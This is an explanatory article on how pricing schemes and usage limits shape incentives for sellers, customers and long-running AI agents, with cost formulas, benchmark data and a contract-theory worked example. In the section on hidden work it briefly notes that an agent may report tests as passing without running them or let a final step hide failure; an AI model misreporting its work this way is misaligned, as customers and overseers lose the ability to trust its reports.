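# How pricing and usage limits shape the incentives around long-running AI agents

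## What a long-running agent does and what its bill can count

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a web search and reading the results. A long-running agent works for many minutes, hours or days without a person directing each step. Companies sell these agents for programming, research and customer service, and charge by the amount of text the model processes, by the hour, by the request, by monthly subscription or by the finished task. Each pricing method gives the seller or the customer a reason to prefer longer runs, shorter runs, or work that the other cannot see.

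An agent decides how much work to do, so nothing in its design bounds the cost of a task. In an interview for McKinsey Quarterly's *Cost versus value*, David Tepper, whose company Pay-i sells software for tracking AI costs, separates agents from two simpler products. In a workflow, ordinary software calls a model at one or more points. In a pipeline, programmers fix the series of steps beforehand, so the number of model calls has a ceiling. An agent receives a broad objective and decides while running which tools to call, in what order and for how long. Tepper says most vendors of "agents" are really selling pipelines, which are often what the customer needs. He has a commercial interest in people worrying about cost, but the distinction is sound regardless, and a buyer should find out which product a vendor is selling before comparing prices.

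### One coding job from request to finished change

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a small job in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A customer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The request goes first to the harness, the software that gives the model context, runs its tools and controls when it is called again. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a description of each tool, then sends all of it to the model as tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that sellers bill for. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of about four English characters per token.

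The model responds with a tool call, a command to run the tests. The harness runs them, gets three failures and adds the output to the context. On the second call, the model uses a tool to read the code and the test file, and the harness adds both to the context. On the third, the model edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth, it writes a sentence telling the customer that the bug is fixed. The loop ends because this response contains no tool call.

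Each of those four calls to the model is a turn, and the whole sequence is a run. Companies define "turn" differently. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) uses it for everything between the customer's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of ten turns could therefore allow very different amounts of work in two products.

At every turn the harness resends the whole conversation with the newest result added at the end, so the input keeps growing. Bolin explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leaves the earlier text unchanged so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done. Providers bill this reused input, known as cached tokens, at a lower rate. Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached tokens on most models. If the harness changes the list of tools halfway through a run, the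 provider has to process the text again, and the customer may never learn why that turn cost more.

Customers also don't see all of the output. While working out an answer, the model writes reasoning tokens. OpenAI bills these as output and shows at most a summary of them, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide for programmers. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. On larger jobs the model may also start subagents, further agents that each do part of the job and return only their final response. This keeps the main agent's context short, but the subagents' tokens still cost money. Anthropic's toolkit leaves those tokens out of its basic usage figure and reports the total for the main agent and all its subagents in a different field.

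Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave agents 500 problems from real software projects and sorted the turns of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by what the agent was doing. Setting up took 10% of the turns, exploring the code 30%, fixing it 34%, validating the fix 17% and closing out the job 10%. About two thirds of the turns therefore went on something other than the fix. In one run they traced to the end, the agent planned in turn 1, read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug in turn 10, ran tests in turns 23 and 28, and summarised its fix in turn 31. A customer who receives only the changed code has little way of knowing how much other work the agent did.

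### Who is party to the run, and who can end it

The model developer trains the model and usually sells access to it. A reseller buys that access and builds a product with it. The seller is whichever of the two charges the customer. For instance, Amazon and Google offer Claude models on their own clouds and send their own invoices. The customer pays the seller and wants the job done.

The fourth party, the agent, receives none of the payment, but its judgement often determines how long everyone else keeps paying. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) propose treating an agent as if it maximised the customer's payment minus the cost of the work, though they concede that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. When first analysing a price scheme, it seems safer to ask what the companies gain and to test the agent's own response to prices separately, by experiment.

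Who controls the length of a run depends on the product. Customers who build their own agent on a developer's model can cap its turns or spending in code. Anthropic warns that without a limit, the loop continues until the model finishes on its own, which can take a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase". In an interactive coding assistant, the model also decides when it has finished, and the customer then inspects the result and writes the next prompt. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes two arrangements that take this decision away from the model. In a goal-based loop, the customer writes down what counts as done. A second model checks that condition whenever the first tries to stop, and sends the first back to work until it meets the goal or reaches a maximum number of attempts. In a scheduled loop, each run ends when its task is done, but new runs keep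 starting until the customer cancels the schedule or the work runs out.

A company that delivers only a result keeps nearly all of this control. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) assumes such an arrangement, in which the buyer observes the quality of the output but not the choice of model or the number of tokens spent. Even where the customer can interrupt at will, the seller usually picks the default level of reasoning effort, and many customers will presumably leave it unchanged.

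External limits can end a run regardless of what the agent or its stop condition would have done. An allowance is the amount of use a subscription includes for a set period. A rate limit is the maximum use allowed within a period, such as a minute, five hours or a week. A spending cap stops use at a set amount of money, whereas an alert only sends a warning. None of these limits depends on how close the job is to completion. With a cap of two turns, the auth.ts run would have stopped after the agent had read the files but before it had changed a line, and the customer would have paid for the diagnostic work without receiving a diagnosis.

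### What each meter counts

The quantity a bill counts is its meter. Five are in use or on offer for agents, and sellers often combine them.

| Meter | What the seller counts | What goes uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes, with separate rates for fresh input, cached input and output | Whether the job succeeded; whether the tokens were needed |
| Running time | Time during which the session is active | How much the agent got done in that time; usually, time spent waiting for the customer |
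| Prompts or sessions | Requests sent, or runs started | The turns, tokens and subagents behind each request |
| Subscription with an allowance | A flat fee, plus use measured against the allowance | Differences in use below the ceiling; the value of the work |
| Finished tasks | Results that pass an agreed test | Failed attempts, the length of the run, and any quality the test does not cover |

Anthropic's hosted agent service combines the first two meters. In the company's example, a one-hour coding session with the model Claude Opus 5 costs 70.5 cents: 25 cents for 50,000 input tokens, 37.5 cents for 15,000 output tokens and 8 cents for the hour of running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to 52.5 cents. Neither total depends on whether the code worked. Anthropic doesn't charge for running time while the session waits for a message or for the customer's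 permission to use a tool.

That last point is a recurring complaint about agents sold by use. Bai and colleagues note that customers learn the price only when the task is over and pay even if it has failed. Failed tasks can also cost more than successful ones. On the 100 problems that none of their eight models solved, the models generally used more tokens than on the problems all of them solved. They suggest this is probably because models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. Charging per finished task would shift that loss to the seller. No meter in the table counts the time the customer spends checking the result, which may be the larger expense for a long run.

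### Moral hazard, or the mechanic's bill

The underlying problem is what economists call moral hazard, which arises when one party pays for effort it cannot observe. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper on that year's Nobel prize in economics, moral hazard requires both that the parties' interests conflict and that one of them cannot fully observe what the other does. A worker who fully shared the employer's interests would need no incentive, and an employer who could observe everything the worker did could pay for exactly that work.

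Car repair has both conditions. The driver cannot tell what the car needs, and often cannot tell afterwards what the garage did. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of experiments on such markets, distinguishes three ways for the mechanic to take advantage. He can replace more parts than the car needs, do too little to get it running, or charge for work he never did. How he charges changes which of these is profitable. A mechanic paid by the hour earns more from a slow, thorough job, whether or not the car needs one. One who has quoted a fixed fee earns the same however long he takes, so he gains by finishing early, even if the repair may not last.

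The same survey describes two partial remedies. If the garage is liable when the car still does not run, it has no reason to do too little work, but it may still do too much. If the driver can inspect the replaced parts, the garage cannot easily bill for parts it never fitted, but the old parts do not prove that the car needed new ones. For an agent, a full log of its turns is like the replaced parts, and a test suite that the customer runs independently is like driving the car home to see whether the repair worked.

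Kerschbamer and Sutter report an experiment on how far people act on such incentives. Researchers posing as passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens, where the fare depends on distance and time, much as a bill for an agent might depend on tokens and hours. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who said they did not know the city than with apparent locals, adding roughly 5% to the distance. They overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%. Drivers cheated more when they thought the passenger was less able to check the route or the fare. Still, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare for the route, even though the driver had no prospect of repeat business, so an incentive to cheat is a poor predictor of what any single seller will do.

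Paying by the job can work very well where results are easy to check. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that when the Safelite Glass Corporation, an American car-glass firm, moved its workers to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44% and profits rose too. Piece rates suit this work because a bad windscreen is soon noticed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a less favourable example, in which teachers paid by test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as creativity. Paying for code that passes its tests carries a similar risk, because the code can still be miserable to maintain.

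### Longer runs, early stopping and three kinds of hidden work

To judge a price scheme for agents, one can ask whether it rewards longer runs, hidden work or early stopping, and whom it rewards in each case. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that payment per token can make an agent wordy, while a subscription can lead it to lower quality to cut costs. Two companies in the same supply chain may also have opposing incentives. If a reseller buys tokens from a model developer and charges its customers a flat monthly fee, every extra turn costs the reseller money and brings the developer revenue.

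Customers also create bad incentives. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* that treating token use as a sign of productive effort encourages agents to compute more than the job requires. Limiting output to save money can backfire too. OpenAI warns that a tight limit may cut the model off while it is still reasoning, so the customer pays for the tokens but receives no visible answer.

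Hidden work covers three situations that call for different remedies. In one, the seller bills for work the customer cannot see, such as reasoning tokens or messages between subagents. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured four OpenAI reasoning models of the time and found between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every token of the answer. Providers have decent reasons to withhold this text, since it is long and messy and would help competitors copy their methods. But a provider could also pad it with filler, or split a task into needlessly small pieces, and an outsider would struggle to notice. When Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to estimate how much reasoning a task had taken, the estimates were right less than half the time on every set of tasks. They argue that providers have the opportunity and motive to pad bills, but they do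 not show that any particular company does so.

In other cases, the agent does work that nobody pays for directly. Anthropic does not charge for a web search that ends in an error, and a seller paid by the finished task bears the cost of every failed attempt. This saves the customer money in the short run, but it also leaves them no reason to economise on work that appears free and gives the seller a strong reason to do less of it.

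In the remaining case, somebody skips work and reports it as done. A seller may charge for a strong model and quietly use a cheaper one, or report tokens that no model produced. An agent may say that the tests pass without having run them. Tepper writes in McKinsey Quarterly that agents usually fail a few steps before the last one, and that the last step may hide the failure. Padding leaves a large number on the invoice that someone can question, but skipped work can leave an ordinary bill and a plausible summary, so the customer has to check the result or the log of the run to find it.

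## Measuring what a run costs

A run twice as long usually costs more than twice as much, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. Suppose the first turn reads c tokens of starting context (the request, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions), and each turn then adds d tokens of model output and tool results. The second turn reads c + d tokens, the third reads c + 2d, and turn number t reads c + (t − 1)d. Over a run of T turns, the total input in tokens is

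Tc + dT(T − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the second grows roughly with its square. With c at 20,000 and d at 2,000, a run of 50 turns reads 3.45 million tokens, of which 1 million come from resending the starting context. A run of 100 turns reads 11.9 million, almost three and a half times as many.

### What caching does to the bill

Nearly all of that input is text the provider has already processed, so the bill depends heavily on the price of cached tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable general model, lists prices per million tokens of $8 for fresh input, $40 for output and 20 cents for cached input. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in the cache for five minutes, which would be $10 per million tokens here.

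In the 100-turn example, storing 218,000 tokens in the cache once each costs $2.18, and reading 11.68 million tokens back from it costs $2.34. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each turn, output costs another $2.00, for a total of $6.52. The same run would cost $97.20 without caching. The table compares these costs with those for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* prices at $12.50 per million tokens stored, $1 per million for cached input and $50 per million for output.

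| | 50 turns | 100 turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 3.45 million | 11.9 million | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.2 without caching | $28.60 | $97.20 | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.2 with caching | $2.85 | $6.52 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra with caching | $6.06 | $16.91 | 2.8 times |

Caching saves at least nine tenths of the Fable 5.2 bill, but doubling the length of the run still more than doubles the cost. New text and output cost four cents at every turn. Rereading the old text costs less than half a cent at first and reaches four cents around turn 92, when the context is 200,000 tokens long. If cached input cost a tenth of the fresh price, as it does on most Claude models, rereading would reach four cents at turn 17 and the 100-turn run would cost $13.53. Anthropic moved its top model to the lower rate in September 2026, cutting the price of cached input by 75%. According to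 Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), this should make long-running agents cheaper to operate.

Cache expiry and surcharges on long prompts matter more as runs get longer. Cached text expires, so if a test suite keeps the agent waiting for more than five minutes when the context holds 200,000 tokens, the next turn may cost $2.00 to store that text again instead of four cents to read it. One such lapse adds almost a third to the cost of the example run. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the input price, which would add only $1.31 over the whole run, so it's the better choice for an agent that waits on slow tools. OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which the example run would do at turn 128. Anthropic charges the same rate up to a million tokens.

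### Where the formula holds

Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, examined 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared 35 successive releases of a coding agent's harness and found a correlation of 0.941 between tokens used and turns taken. Over those releases, token use rose and the first turn's prompt grew by about 8%, but the share of tasks solved stayed flat. A customer's costs can therefore rise through software updates even if prices stay the same.

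In practice d varies from turn to turn, and text that arrives earlier is reread more times. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a rule for joining two stretches of a run, in which the model rereads whatever the first stretch added to the context on every call in the second. A 10,000-token log file adds 900,000 tokens of rereading if the agent opens it at turn 10 of 100, but 100,000 if the agent opens it at turn 90.

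Trimming tool results can make a run more expensive, even when trimming early and hard seems like the way to save money. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

The formula also needs adjusting for very long runs, because a model's context window limits how much it can read at once. In *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks with runs of up to 24 hours, the harness condensed the conversation whenever it filled 90% of the window. Input per turn then drops and starts growing again. The square term applies between condensations, but over many of them the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

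### How much runs of the same job vary

These calculations assume the number of turns is known, but the agent decides that as it works. Bai and colleagues measured token use on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set that includes tests to show whether a fix works. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers attempted every problem four times, making 16,000 runs. An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question.

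When the same model attempted the same problem several times, its most expensive run usually cost about twice as much as its cheapest. In the most extreme cases, it cost 30 times as much.

Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off, and often declined at the highest costs. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The spending may not have caused the failures, because an agent has more to do when a run is going badly. But an unusually large bill gives a customer some reason to check the work more carefully.

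On the problems that no model solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each used under half a million extra tokens, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million. Across all the problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. A difference that large can easily cancel out the savings from a lower price per token.

Neither human experts nor the models forecast these costs well. The experts had rated each problem by how long a programmer would need, but their ratings predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Bai and colleagues also let each model inspect the code and estimate its own token use. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low. For two of the older Claude models, producing the estimate cost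 more than twice as much as doing the job.

Most of those models date from 2025, but token use still varies widely in newer ones. Ouyang and colleagues recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that token use on one task could vary more than tenfold. Token use also depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the median Opus 4.6 run used 258,000 tokens in one harness and 471,000 in another, with almost the same number of calls. The more expensive harness also solved more problems, 54% against 42%, so it may well have been worth the money.

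Forecasts of token use also remain poor. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for ranges that should contain its token use 90% of the time, but they did so only 53% of the time. Ranges from a statistical forecaster trained on earlier runs contained it 82% of the time. That forecaster's point estimates were on average slightly worse than the best rival method's before a run began, but its errors were 28% smaller than the best rival's once runs were under way. For now, a warning partway through a run is more realistic than a firm quote at the start.

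### What a vaguer request adds

Customers do control how they describe the job. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) took five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and wrote twelve descriptions of each. He ran Kimi K3, a newer model from the maker of Kimi K2, 15 times on each description at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user needed raised spending by 29.7%. This estimate is uncertain (90% interval 5.1% to 58.7%), and one task raises it considerably, with a 115% increase compared with 13% to 24% on the other four. Removing any single section made little difference, except that runs took 7% more turns without the worked examples of correct behaviour. At low effort, the raw output of the failing tests, given without explanation, led to cheaper runs than any other realistic description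 on four of the five tasks. A concrete account of what must pass seems to help more than a tidy document. Reasoning effort had a larger effect than these changes to the description, raising the average cost of a run from 12 cents at the lowest setting to 56 cents at the highest.

Better descriptions lowered the average cost but did not make costs steadier. Repeats of an identical request typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs should fall between 75% and 134% of the usual cost. This figure and the thirtyfold gap measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. If costs follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption for such quantities, a spread of 1.34 would make the most expensive of four runs about 1.8 times the cheapest, close to the typical twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found.

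So the difference is in the extremes, which Smékal's experiment had little chance of producing. Thirtyfold is the largest gap among 4,000 pairs of model and problem, many of them failures. Smékal's figure is a median for one model on five tasks, four of which it solved at least 98% of the time. He also stopped every run at 120 turns or $4, which cuts off the kind of run that produces a huge gap.

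His first limit, 60 turns, stopped 112 runs, more often those with sparse descriptions. When he ran them again with the higher limit, 108 finished. Anyone measuring costs under a tight cap will underestimate both the cost and the success rate of the longest jobs.

### Cost per success

Since costs depend on the model, the harness, the settings and the task, a buyer has to measure them on its own work. Published benchmarks are a weak substitute, because their runs are often much shorter than those of people using coding agents, as *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found when it compared the two. The buyer's total bill doesn't help much either. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at one company for five weeks and grouped together weeks in which they saved similar numbers of code changes. Within each group, spending at the 90th percentile was between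 39 and 240 times spending at the 10th. In a survey at the same company, most technical staff also reported using agents for work that a count of code changes misses, such as research and planning.

A better method is for the buyer to collect recent tasks that resemble the intended work, including some that went badly when people did them, and to decide beforehand what test each result must pass. The buyer then runs the agent several times on each task, with the same model, effort setting, harness and task description, and with any cap set high. If the final product will show the agent a budget, the trial should too, because seeing one may change how the agent behaves.

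The record of each run should include the outcome, the number of turns, the time taken, any tool fees, and separate token counts for fresh input, cache storage, cached input and output. The seller usually supplies these token counts and could inflate them, but a total without the breakdown is of little use. *BixBench3* lacked the cache storage counts for one model, so it could only narrow that model's input price to between $5 and $6.25 per million tokens.

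Smékal's experiment also suggests that people who have already measured similar tasks can estimate a new task's cost from a single trial run. After one run costing 11 cents, the median error in predicting the task's cost under other descriptions and effort settings was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial run. Ten trial runs only reduced the error to 25%.

The most useful measure of cost is the mean cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. An agent that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $7.50 per success. One that costs $2.50 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $6.25 per success, so it looks like the better buy. But if checking each result takes $10 worth of a person's time, the first agent costs $20 per success and the second $31.25. Checking costs usually favour the agent that fails less often, so buyers who leave them out will tend to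 choose the wrong one.

A small trial can also mislead. If the 40% success rate comes from only 20 runs, its standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be $4.90 or $8.60 instead of $6.25. Rare expensive runs are even harder to detect, because 20 runs have less than a one in five chance of including an event that happens once in a hundred runs.

Dividing by the success rate is exact if failed tasks can be retried with the same chance of success, but tasks that fail once tend to be harder than average and so more likely to fail again. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an agent could retry the tasks it had failed. It solved 27.9% of the tasks with one attempt each. A second attempt would have raised this to 48% if every task had had the same chance of success, but the actual figure was 36.3%. With up to 11 attempts, the agent solved 61.1%, but token use per solved task rose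 from 8.5 million to 23.7 million. The last three rounds of retries used about 94 million tokens for each additional success. Someone deciding whether to retry needs the number of tokens per additional success, because the average per solved task greatly understates what late attempts use.

### Who bears the expensive runs

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. If 90 of 100 runs cost $3, nine cost $10 and one costs $90, the typical run costs $3, the mean is $4.50, and the $90 run accounts for a fifth of the total.

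A customer who pays by the token and buys ten of these runs a month will usually spend about $36, but in roughly one month out of ten the bill will be about $123. A seller with thousands of runs averages close to $4.50 per run every month, so it can offer a fixed price and absorb the variation more easily than most customers could. It must base that price on the mean, because at $3, which looks right for nine runs in ten, it would fail to recover a third of its costs.

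Pooling protects the seller only while expensive runs are unrelated. A new release of the harness can make every run longer at once, and customers with the hardest tasks have the most to gain from a fixed price. Larger jobs are also riskier for the seller. Smékal found that the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, and in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive problems also varied most between runs.

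### Runs that last for hours

In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the median GPT-5.4 run on a coding problem took 129 seconds. Much less is known about long runs. Like most people, the philosopher Toby Ord had little idea what an hour of software engineering by an agent cost, so he asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for its cost data. Several benchmarks from autumn 2026 now give some figures.

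*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Its average task took 262 calls, 94 minutes of model time and $48.40 at list prices. The first hour accounted for 18% of spending, the second for 31% and the third for 51%, which is fairly close to the 11%, 33% and 56% expected if total cost grew purely with the square of time. But 58% of successes came in the first hour and 21% in each of the other two, so a success cost $90 in the first hour and $708 in the third.

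Cost also varied widely between models. Running all 77 tasks cost about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and about $30,600 with GPT-6 Astra. Each solved task cost $19 with hy4 and $838 with Astra. Those figures imply that Astra solved more than twice as many tasks, so a buyer who chose only by cost per solved task would get a model that leaves most of the tasks unsolved.

The price of cached input can largely determine the cost of a run this long. In *RLE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on robot-learning work, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both ran for about two and a half hours per task, at a weighted average cost of $39.00 for Astra and $22.81 for Fable 5.1. Each model read about 2.6 billion tokens over 51 runs, more than 98% of them from the cache. At list prices, that cached input cost about $2,550 for Astra and $660 for Fable 5.1. The difference more than accounts for the gap between their total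 bills of $3,899 and $2,247.

Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase of a run, whereas in Smékal's experiment output made up 51% of spending and only 2.7% of tokens. Either can be the larger cost, depending on the length of the run and the price of cached tokens. Customers should work out which is larger for their runs before paying anyone to shorten prompts.

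Measuring such runs properly is expensive. *AgentTime* (2026) tested whether agents can control how long they work, with requested durations from minutes to many hours. Its 666 runs per agent cost about $3,000 for the cheapest of three agents and $12,000 for the most expensive. The study ran almost every combination of task and duration only once, so it could not separate the effect of the requested duration from ordinary variation between runs. A company with a smaller budget will probably have to repeat its medium-length tasks and treat its few very long runs as anecdotal evidence.

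Splitting a long job into several shorter sessions may be cheaper. In the earlier example, two 50-turn runs together read 6.9 million tokens, while one 100-turn run read 11.9 million. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with repeated independent attempts. The long sessions improved faster at first but fell behind as they grew, so several shorter sessions could do better on the same number of tokens. Jobs that depend on everything learned so far will gain less, since each new session has to find some of it again.

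METR compared the cost of AI agents with that of human engineers by giving six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a program that people had already heavily optimised, The Decoder reported in August 2026. Human engineers needed about 16 hours for each further 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at METR's assumed wage. METR estimated that agents stopped being cheaper than people once spending reached between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, but stressed that its estimate for human work was very uncertain.

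## Working out who gains from one more step

METR's comparison implies that spending on an agent stops being worthwhile at some point. Whether anyone stops the run there depends on who pays for the next step and who benefits from it. Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson, in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, give a formula for this that is simple enough to work through by hand. They assume that success rises with the number of tokens in this way:

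q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens used and q(x) is the resulting success rate. M is the success rate the agent would approach if it could run forever. The constant k determines how quickly the success rate approaches M. Each further 1/k tokens closes about 63% of the remaining gap, so every token adds less than the one before it.

Suppose the seller receives a fee F for each success, pays c for each token and decides when to stop. One more token raises the success rate by Mke^(−kx), so it brings in F × Mke^(−kx) in expected fees and costs c. The seller gains by continuing as long as the first amount is larger. Setting the two equal gives the stopping point:

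x* = (1/k) ln(F × M × k / c)

Because of the logarithm, doubling the fee F lengthens the run by a fixed amount instead of doubling it. If the fee is below c/(Mk), even the first token costs more than it earns, and the seller does best to do nothing. Replacing F with the full value of the result gives the efficient length, which maximises the combined gain of customer and seller.

### One job under each scheme

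For example, a job might be worth $20 to the customer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With tokens counted in millions, let M = 0.8 and k = 0.5, and let each million tokens cost the seller $1. The efficient run then uses 2 ln 8, or 4.16, million tokens and succeeds 70% of the time. At that length, another 100,000 tokens would cost ten cents and raise the success rate by about half a percentage point, which is also worth ten cents. The run produces $14.00 of expected value for $4.16, so the customer and seller have $9.84 to share.

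At 3 million tokens, the run should continue. The next 100,000 tokens add 0.87 percentage points, worth 17 cents, and cost 10 cents. The price scheme determines how the two sides share the 7-cent gain.

| Price scheme | Customer's gain from the next 100,000 tokens | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 per million tokens | 2 cents | 5 cents |
| $6 per success | 12 cents | −5 cents |
| $20 per success | 0 | 7 cents |
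| Flat fee | 17 cents | −10 cents |

A negative number means that side would rather the run had already ended. The next table gives rounded figures for each scheme, up to the point where whoever controls the run would stop it.

| Price scheme | Who decides | Tokens (millions) | Success rate | Customer's gain | Seller's profit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 per million tokens | Customer | 3.35 | 65% | $7.98 | $1.67 | $9.65 |
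| $1.50 per million tokens | Seller | 10.6 | 80% | $0 | $5.31 | $5.31 |
| $6 per success | Seller | 1.75 | 47% | $6.53 | $1.05 | $7.58 |
| $7.07 per success | Seller | 2.08 | 52% | $6.69 | $1.58 | $8.26 |
| $20 per success | Seller | 4.16 | 70% | $0 | $9.84 | $9.84 |

Charging by the token works well here if the customer can stop the run. The customer decides when to stop based on the price of $1.50 per million tokens rather than the seller's lower cost, so the run ends a little early, but the two sides lose only 19 cents between them. If the seller controls the run, it earns 50 cents on every million tokens and has no reason of its own to stop before about 10.6 million, the point beyond which the customer would rather not have bought at all. In a run of that length, the tokens used after the efficient stopping point add $1.92 of value and cost $6.45.

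Charging $6 per success has the opposite effect. The seller bears the whole cost of each extra token but receives only $6 of the $20 that a success is worth, so it stops after 1.75 million tokens. A higher fee would lengthen the run, but the customer would also pay more for successes that would have happened anyway. Sreenivas and Larson show that the customer's best fee, as a share of the result's value, is the square root of the lowest share at which the seller does any work. In this job the seller will start work for a fee of $2.50, an eighth of the value, so the best fee is $7.07. Even at that fee, the run is only half the efficient length.

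A fee per result gives the efficient length only if it equals the full value of the result. At $20, the seller receives all the value an extra token adds, so it makes the right decision about each one. But the customer gains nothing unless the seller pays up front for the right to do the job, which economists call selling the firm. Sreenivas and Larson concede that this isn't always realistic. If the seller can't be made to pay, the customer's best offer is again $7.07.

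Under a flat fee, a seller that decided how long the agent runs and cared only about this job wouldn't run it at all. If the customer decided, the agent would never stop, because every extra token helps a little and costs the customer nothing. Going from 4.16 million to 10 million tokens would be worth $1.89 to the customer but cost the seller $5.84. Anyone selling agents for a flat fee therefore needs to cap usage.

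Combining two of these meters can work better than either alone. If the seller charges $1 per million tokens, exactly its cost, plus $4 per run, a customer who controls the run stops at 4.16 million tokens, and the seller earns the same profit however long the run lasts. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe the same principle for car repairs in *Credence goods in the literature*, a review of research on expert services. A mechanic who makes equal profit on a new cooler and a new gasket has no reason to recommend the wrong one. But the customer has to know the seller's true cost.

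### Does success really follow this curve?

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to six small models that anyone can download, from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. The models answered 2,962 mathematics questions and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers counted how many questions each model answered correctly within each token budget. They added a term to the curve for the tokens a model uses before it gets anything right. On the mathematics questions, this term ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model to about 1,000 for the larger DeepSeek model. The ceilings for those two models were 50% and 92%.

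The curves explained at least 98% of the variation in every case, but that is less impressive than it sounds because the number of correct answers received so far can only rise and must level off once the model has answered everything. Answering one question in a few thousand tokens is also very different from doing a job that takes hours.

Tests of agents also show diminishing returns, though less neatly. *PACE* (2026) fitted the same curve to an agent that plans physical tasks, using separate runs at ten budgets. Success reached 14% at the highest budget but dipped at two intermediate ones, possibly by chance. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models achieved the vast majority of their successes with less than 2.5 million tokens. Most of those successes were on one set of cybersecurity problems. Agents doing AI research in *ResearchGym* (2026)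 typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of the remaining time on retries and similar experiments.

Success can also fall as token use rises, which can't happen in the formula. *BeyondSWE* (2026) found that coding success flattened or declined at high token counts, as Bai and colleagues had found. If the extra tokens are part of the cause, a seller who prolongs a run does more harm than the worked example suggests.

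The formula also counts the cost of the whole token budget, even if the agent finishes early. If the run instead ends as soon as the result passes a test, M can be read as the share of jobs the agent can solve. The longer a run goes without success, the more likely it is that the agent can't solve the job. In the example, continuing is worthwhile until the chance that the job is solvable falls to 10%, which happens at 7.2 million tokens. With that limit, the average run uses 3 million tokens and 78% of runs succeed. A seller paid $6 per success would give up after a little over 4 million tokens, which is again too early. Customers who can test results automatically should therefore set the limit well above the number of tokens they expect to pay for.

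All these calculations require the customer or seller to know the curve. Because token use is hard to predict, Bai and colleagues expect charging by use to remain the most practical option until forecasts improve.

### When the seller can quietly use a cheaper model

So far the seller has chosen only how long to run the agent. Sreenivas and Larson's main addition to contract theory is to let the seller choose the model too, without the customer seeing which one. Suppose a weaker model is available for the $20 job. It costs the seller 20 cents per million tokens and improves at the same rate, but its ceiling is 50%.

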